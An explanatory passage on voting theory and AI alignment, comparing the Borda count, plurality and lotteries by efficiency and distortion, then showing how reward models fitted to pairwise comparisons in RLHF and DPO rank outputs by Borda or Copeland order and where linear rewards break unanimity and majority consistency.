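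To see why, suppose A has a higher average utility than B. Their deviations from those averages have the same distribution, and B's deviation exceeds A's as often as the reverse, so A's higher average gives it more than half of the votes against B. A's utility is distributed like B's but shifted upwards, so A's share of the votes against any third option is at least as high as B's. Adding up these shares gives A a higher Borda score than B.

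For example, suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in a large population, and individual deviations from these averages are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Then 52.8% of people prefer A to B, the same share prefer B to C, and 55.6% prefer A to C. The normalised Borda scores are 0.54, 0.50 and 0.46, which are in the same order as the average utilities.

With a small electorate, chance can still reverse the order. If 100 people from this population vote, B beats A on Borda points about 28% of the time, counting ties as half. With 1,000 voters this falls to about 3%, and with 10,000 it almost never happens. Measuring the voters' utilities directly would help only a little, since B would still come out ahead in about 24% of samples of 100 people and 1% of samples of 1,000. Under these conditions, the probability that the Borda winner has the highest average utility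 in the population approaches one as the electorate grows.

Some differences between people are harmless even though they violate the theorem's conditions. If one person values every option 5 units more than another does, everyone's ranking and the order of the averages stay the same. Some people may also feel more strongly than others about every option, which we can represent by multiplying each person's utilities by a different positive number. This doesn't change the ballots, and it doesn't change the order of the averages either, provided the size of the number is unrelated to which options the person likes.

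In the grant example, the students who care more are also the ones who benefit from mentioning the grant. Low-income students' utility for mentioning it is 16.8 above the average and high-income students' is 4.2 below, while all students have the same utility for leaving it out. The deviations from the average therefore have different distributions for the two options, so the theorem doesn't apply.

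The result can fail when the options' utilities differ in spread, even if the deviations are symmetric. Suppose everyone values B at 1 and C at 0, while half the people value A at 11.2 and the other half value it at −8.8. A's average utility is 1.2, the highest of the three. But because A divides opinion, it gets only half the votes against each rival, for a Borda score of 0.5. B gets half the votes against A and all of them against C, for a score of 0.75, so the Borda count elects B.

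Dependence between options can cause similar errors. If C is a slightly worse version of B and everyone who likes one likes the other, every voter ranks B above C. B may then outscore A even if A is slightly better on average. The theorem therefore applies best when the deviations are like random noise and don't come from shared interests or tastes.

### Distortion

Without assumptions about how utilities vary, we can look for a guarantee that holds in every case. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best option's average utility to the winner's. A distortion of 2 means that the winner always has at least half the average utility of the best option. The measure requires utilities of at least zero. According to Boutilier and colleagues, Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced it in 2006. We assume here that ballots are complete and accurate, and a later section covers the noisy comparisons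 used in AI training.

Suppose three voters rank four options as A > B > C > D, C > B > D > A, and D > B > A > C. B gets 6 Borda points and the others get 4 each, so B wins. But each voter might value her favourite at 0.99, B at 0.01 and the other two at 0. B's total utility is then 0.03, while A, C and D have 0.99 each, 33 times as much. We can make this ratio as large as we like by lowering B's value towards 0, without changing the ballots, so the distortion of the Borda count is unbounded.

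Majority rule has the same problem, because B beats each of the others by two votes to one. The same ballots also fit utilities that make B the best choice by far. If every voter gives both her favourite and B a utility of 1/2, B totals 1.5 and each of the others totals 1/2.

Plurality ties A, C and D here. If every voter's utilities add up to 1, each of these three is guaranteed a total of at least 1/4, because a voter who ranks an option first out of four must value it at 1/4 or more. This guarantee is weak, but the Borda count provides none. In the worst case for A, the first voter, who ranks A first, values all four options equally, the second values C, B and D at 1/3 each, and the third values only D. A's total is then 1/4 and D's is 19/12, about 6.3 times as much.

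Requiring each voter's utilities to add up to 1 gives every voter the same total utility. Without this assumption, one voter could value an option a million times more than anyone else values anything, and plurality's distortion would be unbounded too.

For m options, a plurality winner has at least 1/m of the first places, and each of those voters must value it at 1/m or more. Its average utility is therefore at least 1/m². Since no option can average more than 1, the distortion is at most m². In the following case it reaches about half of that:

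- A has 1/m of the first places (with a tie or a tiny lead), and its supporters value all options equally.
- Another 1/m of the voters value only B.
- The rest value their favourite and B at 1/2 each.

A averages 1/m² and B averages 1/m² + 1/2, so the ratio is 1 + m²/2. With ten options, that is 51.

No other rule that picks a single winner from the ballots can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Suppose B comes second on every ballot and each of the other m − 1 options comes first on the same number of ballots. If a rule elects B, B may be worth nothing to any voter. If it elects another option, that option's supporters may value everything equally, while the other voters split their utility equally between their favourite and B. B's total utility is then 1 + m(m − 2)/2 times the winner's.

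The bounds depend on how we scale utilities. If we set each voter's best option to 1 and worst to 0, as relative utilitarianism does, a first choice is always worth 1 rather than as little as 1/m. Plurality's distortion then falls to m, but the Borda count's remains unbounded because a second choice may still be worth nothing.

### What a lottery can guarantee

Choosing the winner at random can reduce the distortion, because no single set of utilities can be the worst case for every possible winner. With the three ballots above, choosing A, C or D with equal probability lowers the distortion from 6.3 to 3. The worst case is then that every voter values their favourite and B equally.

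Boutilier and colleagues proved that, with m options, no lottery can keep the distortion below √m/3 on every profile if each voter's utilities add up to 1. To illustrate their proof with 100 options, suppose 1,000 voters form ten groups of 100, each with a different favourite. Any lottery must give at least one of the ten favourites a probability of 10% or less. Suppose the group that favours this option gives it a utility of 1 and every other option 0, while the other 900 voters value all options at 1/100 each. The total is then 109 for this option and 9 for every other, so the lottery's expected total is at most 0.1 × 109 + 0.9 × 9 = 19, less than a fifth of the best option's total.

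They also found a lottery that comes close to this limit, and a simpler one with a slightly weaker guarantee. The simpler one starts with a coin toss. On heads, every option has an equal chance of being picked. On tails, each option's chance is proportional to its score under the Dowdall rule, which gives 1/k points for place k.

A voter who ranks an option in place k can't value it at more than 1/k, the Dowdall points she gives it, because she values k − 1 others at least as highly and her utilities total 1. An option's Dowdall score is therefore an upper limit on its total utility. If the best option has a high score, the lottery will pick it fairly often, and if it has a low score, it can't be much better than a random option. With m options, the resulting distortion is at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)), which is about 47 for 100 options, whereas plurality's is 5,001.

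These lotteries give up a lot in ordinary cases to secure the guarantee. The simple version ignores the ballots half the time, so it may elect an option that everyone ranks last. Boutilier and colleagues therefore prefer a rule that computes the lottery with the lowest possible distortion for each profile, which they showed a computer can do efficiently.

### Utilities as distances

Another way to limit the worst case is to assume that voters and options have positions, and that voters prefer options closer to them. The positions might be political views, or locations in a city that is deciding where to build a library. The best option is the one with the smallest average distance from the voters, and distortion is the winner's average distance divided by the best option's.

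Distances restrict utilities in a way that adding up to 1 does not. Suppose a share p of the voters prefer W to X, and W and X are a distance D apart. Each voter who prefers W must be at least D/2 from X, so the average distance to X is at least pD/2. Those voters are no further from W than from X, and the others are at most D further. The average distance to W therefore exceeds the average distance to X by at most (1 − p)D. Combining the two gives

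average distance to W ≤ (2/p − 1) × average distance to X

In the example with three voters, two thirds prefer B to each of the other options, so B's average distance is at most twice that of the best option. Under the first assumption, the same ballots gave no guarantee for B.

More than half of voters prefer a Condorcet winner to each rival, so its average distance from voters is always less than three times that of the best option. If there are only two options and the votes are tied, no rule that picks a single winner can guarantee a ratio below three, because the winner's voters may be halfway between the two options while all the others are exactly where the loser is.

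If there is no Condorcet winner, we can elect an option W that wins the most head-to-head contests. With an odd number of voters, W's average distance is at most nine times that of the best option. If another option X beats W, then W must beat some option Y that beats X, because otherwise X would win more contests than W. Y's average distance is at most three times X's, and W's is at most three times Y's.

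The Borda count's guarantee gets worse with every added option. By the limit derived in the third section, at least 1/m of the voters prefer a Borda winner to any given rival, so the distortion is at most 2m − 1. This bound can't be improved. Suppose there are ten options on a line, with X at 0 and the other nine, including W, at 2. Slightly more than 10% of the voters stand at 1, and the rest stand at 0, where X is. Those at 1 are equally far from every option, so they can rank W first and X last. Suppose they do, and the others rank X first and W second. W then wins the Borda count with an average distance of about 1.9, against 0.1 for X, which gives a distortion of about 19, or 2m − 1.

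Plurality has the same bound, for a different reason. An option can win with only 1/m of the first-place votes, and all the other options may be close together at the point where the remaining voters stand. The Borda count would do better in that case. In the example with W and X, plurality and majority rule would both elect X.

### Why the rankings of rules disagree

Here are the results for the two rules with ten options:

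| Rule | Efficiency with uniform utilities | Distortion if utilities add up to 1 | Distortion if utilities are distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 49.8% | 51 | 19 |
| Borda | 95.3% | unbounded | 19 |

The Borda count does far better than plurality on average, worse if utilities add up to 1, and equally well if they are distances. The first two columns differ because a place on the ballot is worth different amounts in each. If a voter's utilities for ten options are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected utility is 0.91 for first place and 0.82 for second, so a rule that ignores second places discards a lot of information. If the utilities only have to add up to 1, first place guarantees at least 0.1 but second place guarantees nothing, so a rule that rewards second places may reward an option that has no utility for the voter.

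The points that plurality, Dowdall and the Borda count give each place correspond to its minimum, maximum and expected utility, respectively. When a voter's utilities for m candidates add up to 1, the first-place candidate has a utility of at least 1/m, and each of the others can have as little as 0. Plurality's points are proportional to these minimums. The candidate in place k can have a utility of at most 1/k, which is the number of points Dowdall gives. Borda points are equally spaced, as are the expected utilities in the uniform case.

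The worst case for the Borda count requires many voters to care greatly about their first choice and hardly at all about their second. This is very unlikely if utilities are independent uniform draws, but it can happen if voters' needs have a common structure. Suppose patients are ranking several drugs, and each patient responds to only one of them and ranks the rest by taste. Their second choices then carry almost no information about benefit, and a drug that every patient ranks second may help none of them. Boutilier and colleagues regard the worst-case model as theoretically interesting but the least practical of the three they study.

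### Fitting the points to data

In their third model, which takes a middle course, a designer collects a sample of profiles in which the real utilities are known and looks for the scoring vector whose winners have the highest average utility. The number of profiles needed for a given accuracy grows at most in proportion to m log m, but finding the best vector is computationally hard.

Boutilier and colleagues tried this on ratings of jokes from the Jester website. They took the eight jokes with the most ratings and the 50,699 users who had rated all of them, and shifted the ratings from a −10 to 10 scale to a 0 to 20 scale. From 100 groups of 100 users each, they learned the points 0.25, 0.15, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 and 0 for first through eighth place. The gap is 0.10 between first and second place and between seventh and last, but only 0.01 between neighboring places in the middle.

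They then tested the learned rule and three others on 406 other groups of 100 users. On average, the best joke's total rating exceeded the winner's by 0.61% under the Borda count, 0.86% under the learned rule, 0.89% under Dowdall and 1.13% under a rule that gives one point to each of the top three. The largest gap was roughly 10% for the first three rules and 15% for the last. Boutilier and colleagues attribute the learned rule's slightly worse result than Borda's to mild overfitting, since 100 groups are far fewer than the theory requires.

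The Borda count thus came close to the best result with real ratings, without any fitting. But the size of the gap in percentage terms depends on where the scale starts. If two jokes have average ratings of 1 and 2 on the original scale, the second average is twice the first. After the shift, the averages are 11 and 12, and the second is only 9% higher. The order of the four rules is therefore more informative than the small percentages, but it comes from ratings of jokes, where few people have much at stake.

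## Why can a reward model trained on comparisons rank outputs by Borda count?

Developers of AI chatbots usually show someone two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They rarely ask for full rankings or utilities. They fit a reward model, a learned function that scores answers, to many such choices. With enough data, the usual way of fitting it ranks the answers by their Borda scores, even though the developers never chose the Borda count. The proof relies on several conditions, some of which real training only partly meets.

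### From comparisons to a trained system

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called annotators compare pairs of outputs that a language model has produced for the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a score r and assumes that

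chance of preferring a to b = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them.

Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Equivalently, they minimise the sum, over all comparisons, of

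log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

In the third step, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the solution for a system that can assign any probability to any output. The new probability of output a is proportional to

(old probability of a) × e^(β r(a))

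where β is larger when the penalty is weaker.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the system on the comparisons without a separate reward model, making preferred outputs more probable relative to rejected ones. It minimises the same Bradley–Terry loss, but replaces the reward with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one.

Researchers still describe this approach as standard in recent papers. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) call learning from human preference data the dominant way to align language models. Halpern and colleagues describe the standard pipeline as collecting comparison labels and fitting a model to them by maximum likelihood, with Bradley–Terry the widely used model. Rawat (2026) devotes a chapter of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* to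 RLHF and lists the post-training of language models among the field uses of reinforcement learning. These researchers' descriptions don't include counts of how many commercial systems use each method.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda order

Suppose we know the pairwise share p(a, c) for every pair of outputs, every pair counts equally, and each output can have any score. The loss from the pair a and c is then

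−p(a, c) log σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(c, a) log σ(r(c) − r(a))

If we raise r(a) slightly, this loss changes at the rate σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c), which is the predicted share minus the actual one. At the best fit, these rates must add up to zero over all of a's rivals, because otherwise a small change in r(a) would reduce the total loss. So for every output a,

sum over c ≠ a of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over c ≠ a of p(a, c)

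The right side is a's Borda score (times the number of rivals). To compare two outputs, we need the left side to be the same function for both. We therefore add a's comparison with itself, which is worth σ(0) = 1/2, to each side. The left side becomes f(r(a)), where

f(t) = sum over all c of σ(t − r(c))

This function is the same for every output, and it increases with t because each of its terms does. One output therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

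We can check this on the three-option example from the comparison with utilities, where 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. With C's reward set to 0, the best fit gives A about 1.03 and B about 1.17:

| Comparison | Actual share | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| B over C | 0.90 | 0.76 |

All three predictions are wrong, but each output's total is right. For example, A's predicted shares add up to 0.46 + 0.74 = 1.20, the same as its actual shares. The model understates A's share against B, B's against C and C's against A, each by about 0.14. These errors form a cycle, so they cancel out in the totals, just as Saari's complete cycles cancel out in a Borda count.

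No scores could fit these shares exactly, because odds multiply under the Bradley–Terry model. Odds of 1.5 to 1 for A over B and 9 to 1 for B over C would imply odds of 13.5 to 1 for A over C, or 93% instead of 60%.

The third step of RLHF can turn B's small lead into a large one. Suppose the original system produces A, B and C equally often. With β = 1, the trained system produces B 46% of the time and A 40%. With β = 10, it produces B 81% of the time and A 19%, although A has the highest average utility and a majority prefers it to each of the others. DPO also increases the probability of the output with the highest Borda score by the largest factor, if the system can give each output any probability.

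### Where the theorem comes from

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the theorem for RLHF and noted that Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) had already related preference learning to the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics further back, to a late-1920s paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results, which contains the equation between predicted and actual totals. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the equation in 1952. All three assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in close to its present form in 2009.

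Siththaranjan and colleagues added hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's comparison but isn't given to the reward model as an input. It includes the annotator's identity, mood or carelessness, and the purpose of the comparison. A dataset from the AI company Anthropic, for instance, combines comparisons of which answer is more helpful with comparisons of which is less harmful. The proof uses only the overall shares, so a share of 0.6 has the same effect whether it comes from 60% of people who always prefer A or from one person who chooses A 60% of the time.

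If the Bradley–Terry model is true and everyone makes noisy choices based on the same utilities, the fitted rewards recover those utilities up to a constant. The Borda order is then also the order of average utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option x below 0.8 at x. Half the people valued an option x of 0.8 or more at 2x, and the other half valued it at 0, so the average utility of every option was x. The Borda score, however, rises to 0.9 just below x = 0.8, drops to 0.45 at x = 0.8, and then rises to 0.55 at x = 1. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda score, not average utility.

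### Why no other positional rule would do

Head-to-head tallies don't determine the plurality winner, as the first section showed. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda is the only positional rule whose winner can be determined from those tallies.

Suppose three neighbouring places on the ballot are worth s₁, s₂ and s₃ points, and two voters rank all the options outside those places identically. In the first profile, one voter ranks the remaining three options B, A, C and the other ranks them C, A, B, so A gets 2s₂ points from these places and B gets s₁ + s₃. In the second profile, the voters rank them A, B, C and C, B, A, so A gets s₁ + s₃ and B gets 2s₂. In both profiles, the voters split 1–1 on every comparison among the three, and their comparisons with other options are the same.

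A rule that depends only on the pairwise shares must rank A and B the same way in both profiles. Their totals swap between the profiles, so this is possible only if the totals are equal, which requires s₁ + s₃ = 2s₂. The argument works for any three neighbouring places, so the steps between neighbouring scores must all be equal. The other voters can be the same in both profiles, so the result holds for larger electorates too.

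The proof allows rules that don't award points for places, such as the Copeland rule, which can use the same shares to count how many majority contests each option wins. The Borda ranking comes from fitting the Bradley–Terry model, not from collecting comparisons.

### What the theorem assumes

The equivalence holds exactly under these conditions:

- There are enough data to know the share for every pair of outputs. Halpern and colleagues point out that real data cover only a sparse set of comparisons.
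- Every pair comes up equally often. Uneven sampling can change the order, as a later section explains.
- The same population judges every pair. If experts compared A with B and novices compared B with C, the shares would not describe any single electorate.
- A best fit exists. If everyone prefers A to every other output, raising A's score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a best fit and leaves the Borda order intact.
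- Each output has its own score, which the fit can change without affecting any other.

Practical reward models do not meet the last condition, by design. They must score outputs that nobody has compared, so they compute scores from features that many outputs share. Adjusting the model to improve one output's score therefore changes the scores of others.

### When outputs share features

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, a linear reward, in which an output's reward is a weighted sum of its numerical features. The features might come from a language model that stays fixed while developers fit only the weights.

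Ge and colleagues tested two conditions, unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. Unanimity, the Pareto principle from Arrow's theorem, requires A to score higher than B if everyone prefers A to B. If the majority preferences form a ranking that some linear reward can produce, pairwise majority consistency requires the fitted reward to produce that ranking. The Borda count always satisfies unanimity but can fail pairwise majority consistency. A linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss can fail both.

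Here is an example with invented numbers, which follows the same pattern as their proof. Four answers differ in length and clarity, and the features measure how much longer and clearer each is than C:

| Answer | Length | Clarity | Value to 75% of people (length + 2 × clarity) | Value to 25% of people (−length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 10 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 9 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
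| D | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Everyone prefers D to C, the larger group because D is clearer and the smaller group because D is shorter. If the model could score each answer independently, its rewards would follow the Borda order, which is A (225 points per 100 people), B (175), D (150) and C (50). But the best linear fit gives length a weight of about 0.41 and clarity about 0.12. The rewards are then 1.32 for A, 0.91 for B, 0 for C and −0.03 for D, so C ranks above D.

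To put D above C, the model would have to weight clarity more than length. Raising the weight on clarity above 0.41 would do this, but B's predicted share against C would then be at least 89%, when the actual share is 75%. Lowering the weight on length would push A's predicted share against B, already only 60%, further below 75%. D and C are so alike that either change would hardly improve the prediction for that pair, so the five disputed comparisons outweigh the unanimous one.

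The fit also breaks majority consistency, because it doesn't produce the majority ranking of A, B, D, C, even though a linear reward with weights of 1 and 2 would.

Ge and colleagues proved that these failures occur for a wide class of convex loss functions, so replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with another common one, such as hinge loss, doesn't prevent them. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the proof but say the theorem still holds once it is corrected.

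### Do more flexible models solve the problem?

Both conditions can fail even with a more flexible reward model. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves this for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree in the features. Unanimity can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the size of the weights.

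The polynomial example uses d(d + 1) + 2 outputs for a reward of degree d, which is four for a linear reward, eight for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. This construction therefore needs more outputs to make a more flexible model fail. The theorem shows that no fixed degree is always enough, but it doesn't show how often a large reward model fails on ordinary data.

Hollender and Kraiczy also studied the choice of which outputs to compare. The difference between two outputs has a direction, such as "shorter and clearer", and a size. In the four-answer example, most of the differences are large and point from C or D towards A or B, while the difference in the unanimous comparison is small. If the differences are spread evenly over all directions and are equal in size, a linear reward satisfies unanimity under some further assumptions, but majority consistency can still fail. Developers can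 partly control which outputs are compared, but an even spread over hundreds of features is an idealisation.

Adding features has its own drawback, according to Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. They split a reward model's excess loss (its loss minus the lowest achievable by a model that knows every pairwise share) into two parts. One arises when the features treat different outputs as the same, and the other when the shares, as represented by the features, don't fit any set of scores.

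In their example, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the features can't distinguish A from C, the model must predict a tie between them. If the features distinguish all three, the model still can't fit the preferences perfectly, because they form a cycle. A perfect fit would need r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) each to equal log 2, about 0.69, but these differences always add up to zero. Richer features reduce the first part of the loss and tend to increase the second. In experiments on artificial data and three real preference datasets, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Dong and colleagues extend the result to DPO.

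A smaller loss of the second kind doesn't make the ranking fairer. If the features can't distinguish any of the outputs, this loss is zero only because the features no longer capture the disagreements. There can also be an excess loss when majorities form no cycle, as with the rewards of 1.03, 1.17 and 0 in the earlier example.

### How often a linear reward goes wrong on real rankings

Nasipuri and colleagues measured these failures on data from an experiment in which each member of a five-person group ranked four AI-written statements on a question. They repeatedly drew 500 questions (2,000 statements) and described each statement by 768 features from a fixed language model. A linear reward trained with the Bradley–Terry loss reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences.

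Their own method, which directly penalises a linear reward for going against these preferences, reversed 0.4% and 1.7% of them. A linear reward could therefore have matched nearly all of them, so most of the other method's reversals come from its loss function rather than from a lack of features. These percentages cover only the statements used for fitting, and don't measure how well either method would do on new ones.

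A Borda count of the same ballots would reverse some majority preferences but never a unanimous one, so the 2.2% error rate on unanimous preferences is direct evidence that a linear reward departs from the Borda order. However, developers often train the features together with the final weights, and Halpern and colleagues regard the fixed-feature model as a convenient special case.

### Does RLHF respect majorities after all?

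*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF does satisfy pairwise majority consistency and elect Condorcet winners under plausible assumptions. According to Dong and colleagues' summary, the key assumption is that only one person labels each comparison. This is a common way to collect data, since getting a second label for every pair doubles the cost.

With one label per pair, every share in the data is 1 or 0, so an output's total share is the number of comparisons it won. The fitted rewards therefore rank outputs by number of wins. If the labels are consistent with a ranking, the first output has won every comparison, the second all but one, and so on, so the rewards reproduce that ranking.

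But each majority here consists of a single label. Suppose a randomly chosen person labels each pair in the three-option example. All three labels agree with the population's majorities only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 32% of the time. A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and B does so with probability 0.4 × 0.9, also 36%. So although the fit agrees with every label it receives, it is no more likely to put the Condorcet winner A first than B.

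The argument also holds only if each output has its own score. Suppose the same three kinds of answer recur across thousands of prompts, and each pair of answers gets one label per prompt. A reward model that gives each kind of answer the same score on every prompt can't match every label. It fits the overall shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 instead, and ranks B first. Real reward models fall between these cases because they generalise imperfectly across similar prompts.

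A second way to respect majorities is to collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments do. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these majority labels ranks outputs by the Copeland rule instead of the Borda count. The proof is the same, except that every share is rounded to 1 or 0. In the example, A wins two majority contests, B one and C none. With five labels per pair, A would win both its contests 47% of the time, and B would win both of its contests 31% of the time. As the number of labels grows, A becomes certain to win if the developer takes the majority vote before fitting, and B becomes certain to win otherwise.

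Xiao and colleagues also propose a change to the loss that has this effect. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, the changed loss weights comparisons by which side has the majority, so it satisfies both unanimity and majority consistency, but only when the rewards are unrestricted. Ge and colleagues proved that any linear rule that uses only majority preferences must sometimes violate unanimity.

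## How much average utility can training on comparisons lose?

A reward model that ranks outputs by Borda score can steer a system towards an output that people value much less, on average, than another one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio introduced earlier. The Borda count's distortion is unbounded when ballots are accurate, but the paper assumes that people sometimes choose the option they like less. Under that assumption, the Borda winner always has at least a fixed fraction of the best option's average utility, however many options there are. This guarantee fails when training must also keep the system close to the original model, as in RLHF.

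### What people's mistakes reveal

In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses x over y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y)))

The number β is the same for everyone and measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. (It is unrelated to the β in the previous section's formula for the trained system.) At β = 5, people pick the better option 99% of the time if its utility is higher by 1, 73% if it is higher by 0.2, and 56% if it is higher by 0.05. People who never made mistakes would pick it every time in all three cases, so the mistakes give some information about how much people care.

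This can change the Borda result. In the earlier three-option example, the Borda count chose B although A had the highest average utility. Divided by ten, the utilities of A, B and C are 1, 0.3 and 0.2 for 60% of people, 0, 0.3 and 0.2 for 30%, and 0, 0.1 and 0.2 for 10%:

| | Without mistakes | With β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A over B | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Share choosing A over C | 0.60 | 0.70 |
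| Share choosing B over C | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Borda score of A | 0.60 | **0.69** |
| Borda score of B | **0.65** | 0.46 |
| Borda score of C | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Everyone's utilities for B and C differ by only 0.1, so people often choose the wrong one. B then loses most of the credit it got for beating C, and A wins. B overtakes A again only if β is above about 22, the value at which people choose the better option 90% of the time even with a gap of 0.1.

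Average utilities still can't be recovered exactly from the shares, because the logistic function is curved. At β = 5, a utility gap of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the better option to 12 percentage points above one half. A gap of 1 is ten times as large but raises it to 49 points above, only about four times as much. If the function were a straight line, an option's Borda score would rise linearly with its average utility, and the Borda count would lose no average utility. Because the function flattens out, people with very strong preferences count for less than they would in a sum of utilities.

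### Enclosing the curve between two lines

Gölz and colleagues bound the effect of this curvature with two straight lines. Suppose a person's utilities for two options differ by d, between 0 and 1. The chance of choosing the better option, minus one half, is at most a·d, where a = β/4, and at least b·d, where b = σ(β) − 1/2. The upper line touches the curve at d = 0, and the lower line meets it at d = 0 and d = 1. At β = 5, a is 1.25 and b is 0.49.

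If the person prefers x to y, the chance of choosing x, minus one half, is therefore at most a(u(x) − u(y)). If the person prefers y, it is at most b(u(x) − u(y)), which is negative. Since b is smaller than a and utilities are never negative, both limits are no greater than a·u(x) − b·u(y). This expression is linear in the utilities, so we can average it over people. Writing U for average utility and p(x, y) for the pairwise share, we get

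b·U(x) − a·U(y) ≤ p(x, y) − 1/2 ≤ a·U(x) − b·U(y)

where the left side follows from the same argument with x and y exchanged.

The result depends on the ratio of the two slopes,

a/b = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.53 at β = 5. If two options split the comparisons evenly, for example, neither can have more than 2.53 times the average utility of the other.

### The guarantee for the Borda count

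Let W be the Borda winner and X the option with the highest average utility. Let M be the average utility of a random opponent, drawn with the same frequencies as in the data. Averaging the inequalities over opponents gives

score(W) − 1/2 ≤ a·U(W) − b·M

score(X) − 1/2 ≥ b·U(X) − a·M

W's score is at least one half, like that of any Borda winner. By the first inequality, M is then at most (a/b)·U(W). W's score is also at least as high as X's, so

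b·U(X) ≤ a·U(W) + (a − b)·M

Replacing M with its upper limit turns the right side into (a²/b)·U(W), and therefore

U(X)/U(W) ≤ (a/b)²

The ratio enters twice because the argument compares W with X only indirectly, through their results against the other options. Here are the bounds for several values of β:

| β | Wrong choices when utilities differ by 1 | Best distortion any method can guarantee | Borda distortion is at least | Borda distortion is at most |
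|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.00 |

The third column applies when there are many options and each person makes one comparison. As mistakes become rarer, all the bounds grow without limit, which agrees with the Borda count's unbounded distortion on accurate ballots. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a person might choose a worthless option over an ideal one 1% of the time. At that rate (β = 4.6), the best possible guarantee is 2.34 and the Borda count's distortion is between 3.1 and 5.5.

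To prove the fourth column, they construct populations in which the Borda count does that badly. Here is one of the same kind for β = 5:

| People | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 7% | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 84% | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.124 | 0.090 | 0.036 |

A beats B in 50.03% of comparisons and beats C in 53%, while C beats B in 50.10%. If each option in a pair is drawn independently at random and 99% of draws produce B, people hardly ever compare A with C. C then gets the highest Borda score because it beats B slightly more often than A does, but A's average utility is 3.4 times C's.

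In this model, DPO produces the same system as RLHF for a suitable choice of penalty, so the bounds apply to both. They also apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between two anonymous answers. At β = 5, in the worst case, another language model on the list is between 3.5 and 6.4 times as useful to the average user as the one in first place. The upper limit assumes independent draws, but Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often.

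### A loss that no method can avoid

Suppose there are 100 options and β = 5. For 10% of people, option A has a utility of 1 and every other option has 0. For the remaining 90%, A has a utility of 0 and every other option has 0.044. The average utility is 0.1 for A and about 0.04 for each of the others.

When people compare A with another option, the 10% almost always choose A, and the 90% choose it 44.5% of the time. The overall share is

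0.1 × 0.993 + 0.9 × 0.445 = 0.500

Comparisons between two of the other options also split evenly, because everyone values them equally. If each person makes only one comparison, the data look like coin tosses whichever option is special. A method that can't distinguish these 100 cases must give the special option a probability of 1% or less in at least one of them. Its expected average utility in that case is about 0.04, while the best option's is two and a half times as high. With more options and a smaller minority, this ratio approaches a/b.

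This loss requires many options. With only two, tossing a coin would achieve 70% of A's average utility.

Asking each person for more comparisons could help. If someone compares A with two other options, A wins both comparisons 27.7% of the time, assuming their mistakes are independent. Any other option wins both of its comparisons only 25% of the time. A method that keeps track of who made which comparison could find A. But the usual RLHF loss adds up the comparisons regardless of who made them, so it can't use this pattern.

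Gölz and colleagues prove that the same limit holds, even when each person makes several comparisons, for any method that chooses a Condorcet loser with probability at most 1/m, where m is the number of options. If the 90% value the other options at slightly more than 0.044, A narrowly loses every contest and becomes a Condorcet loser, although it still has by far the highest average utility. The Borda count never chooses a Condorcet loser, so it has to choose an option with lower average utility than A.

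### When the system must stay close to the original model

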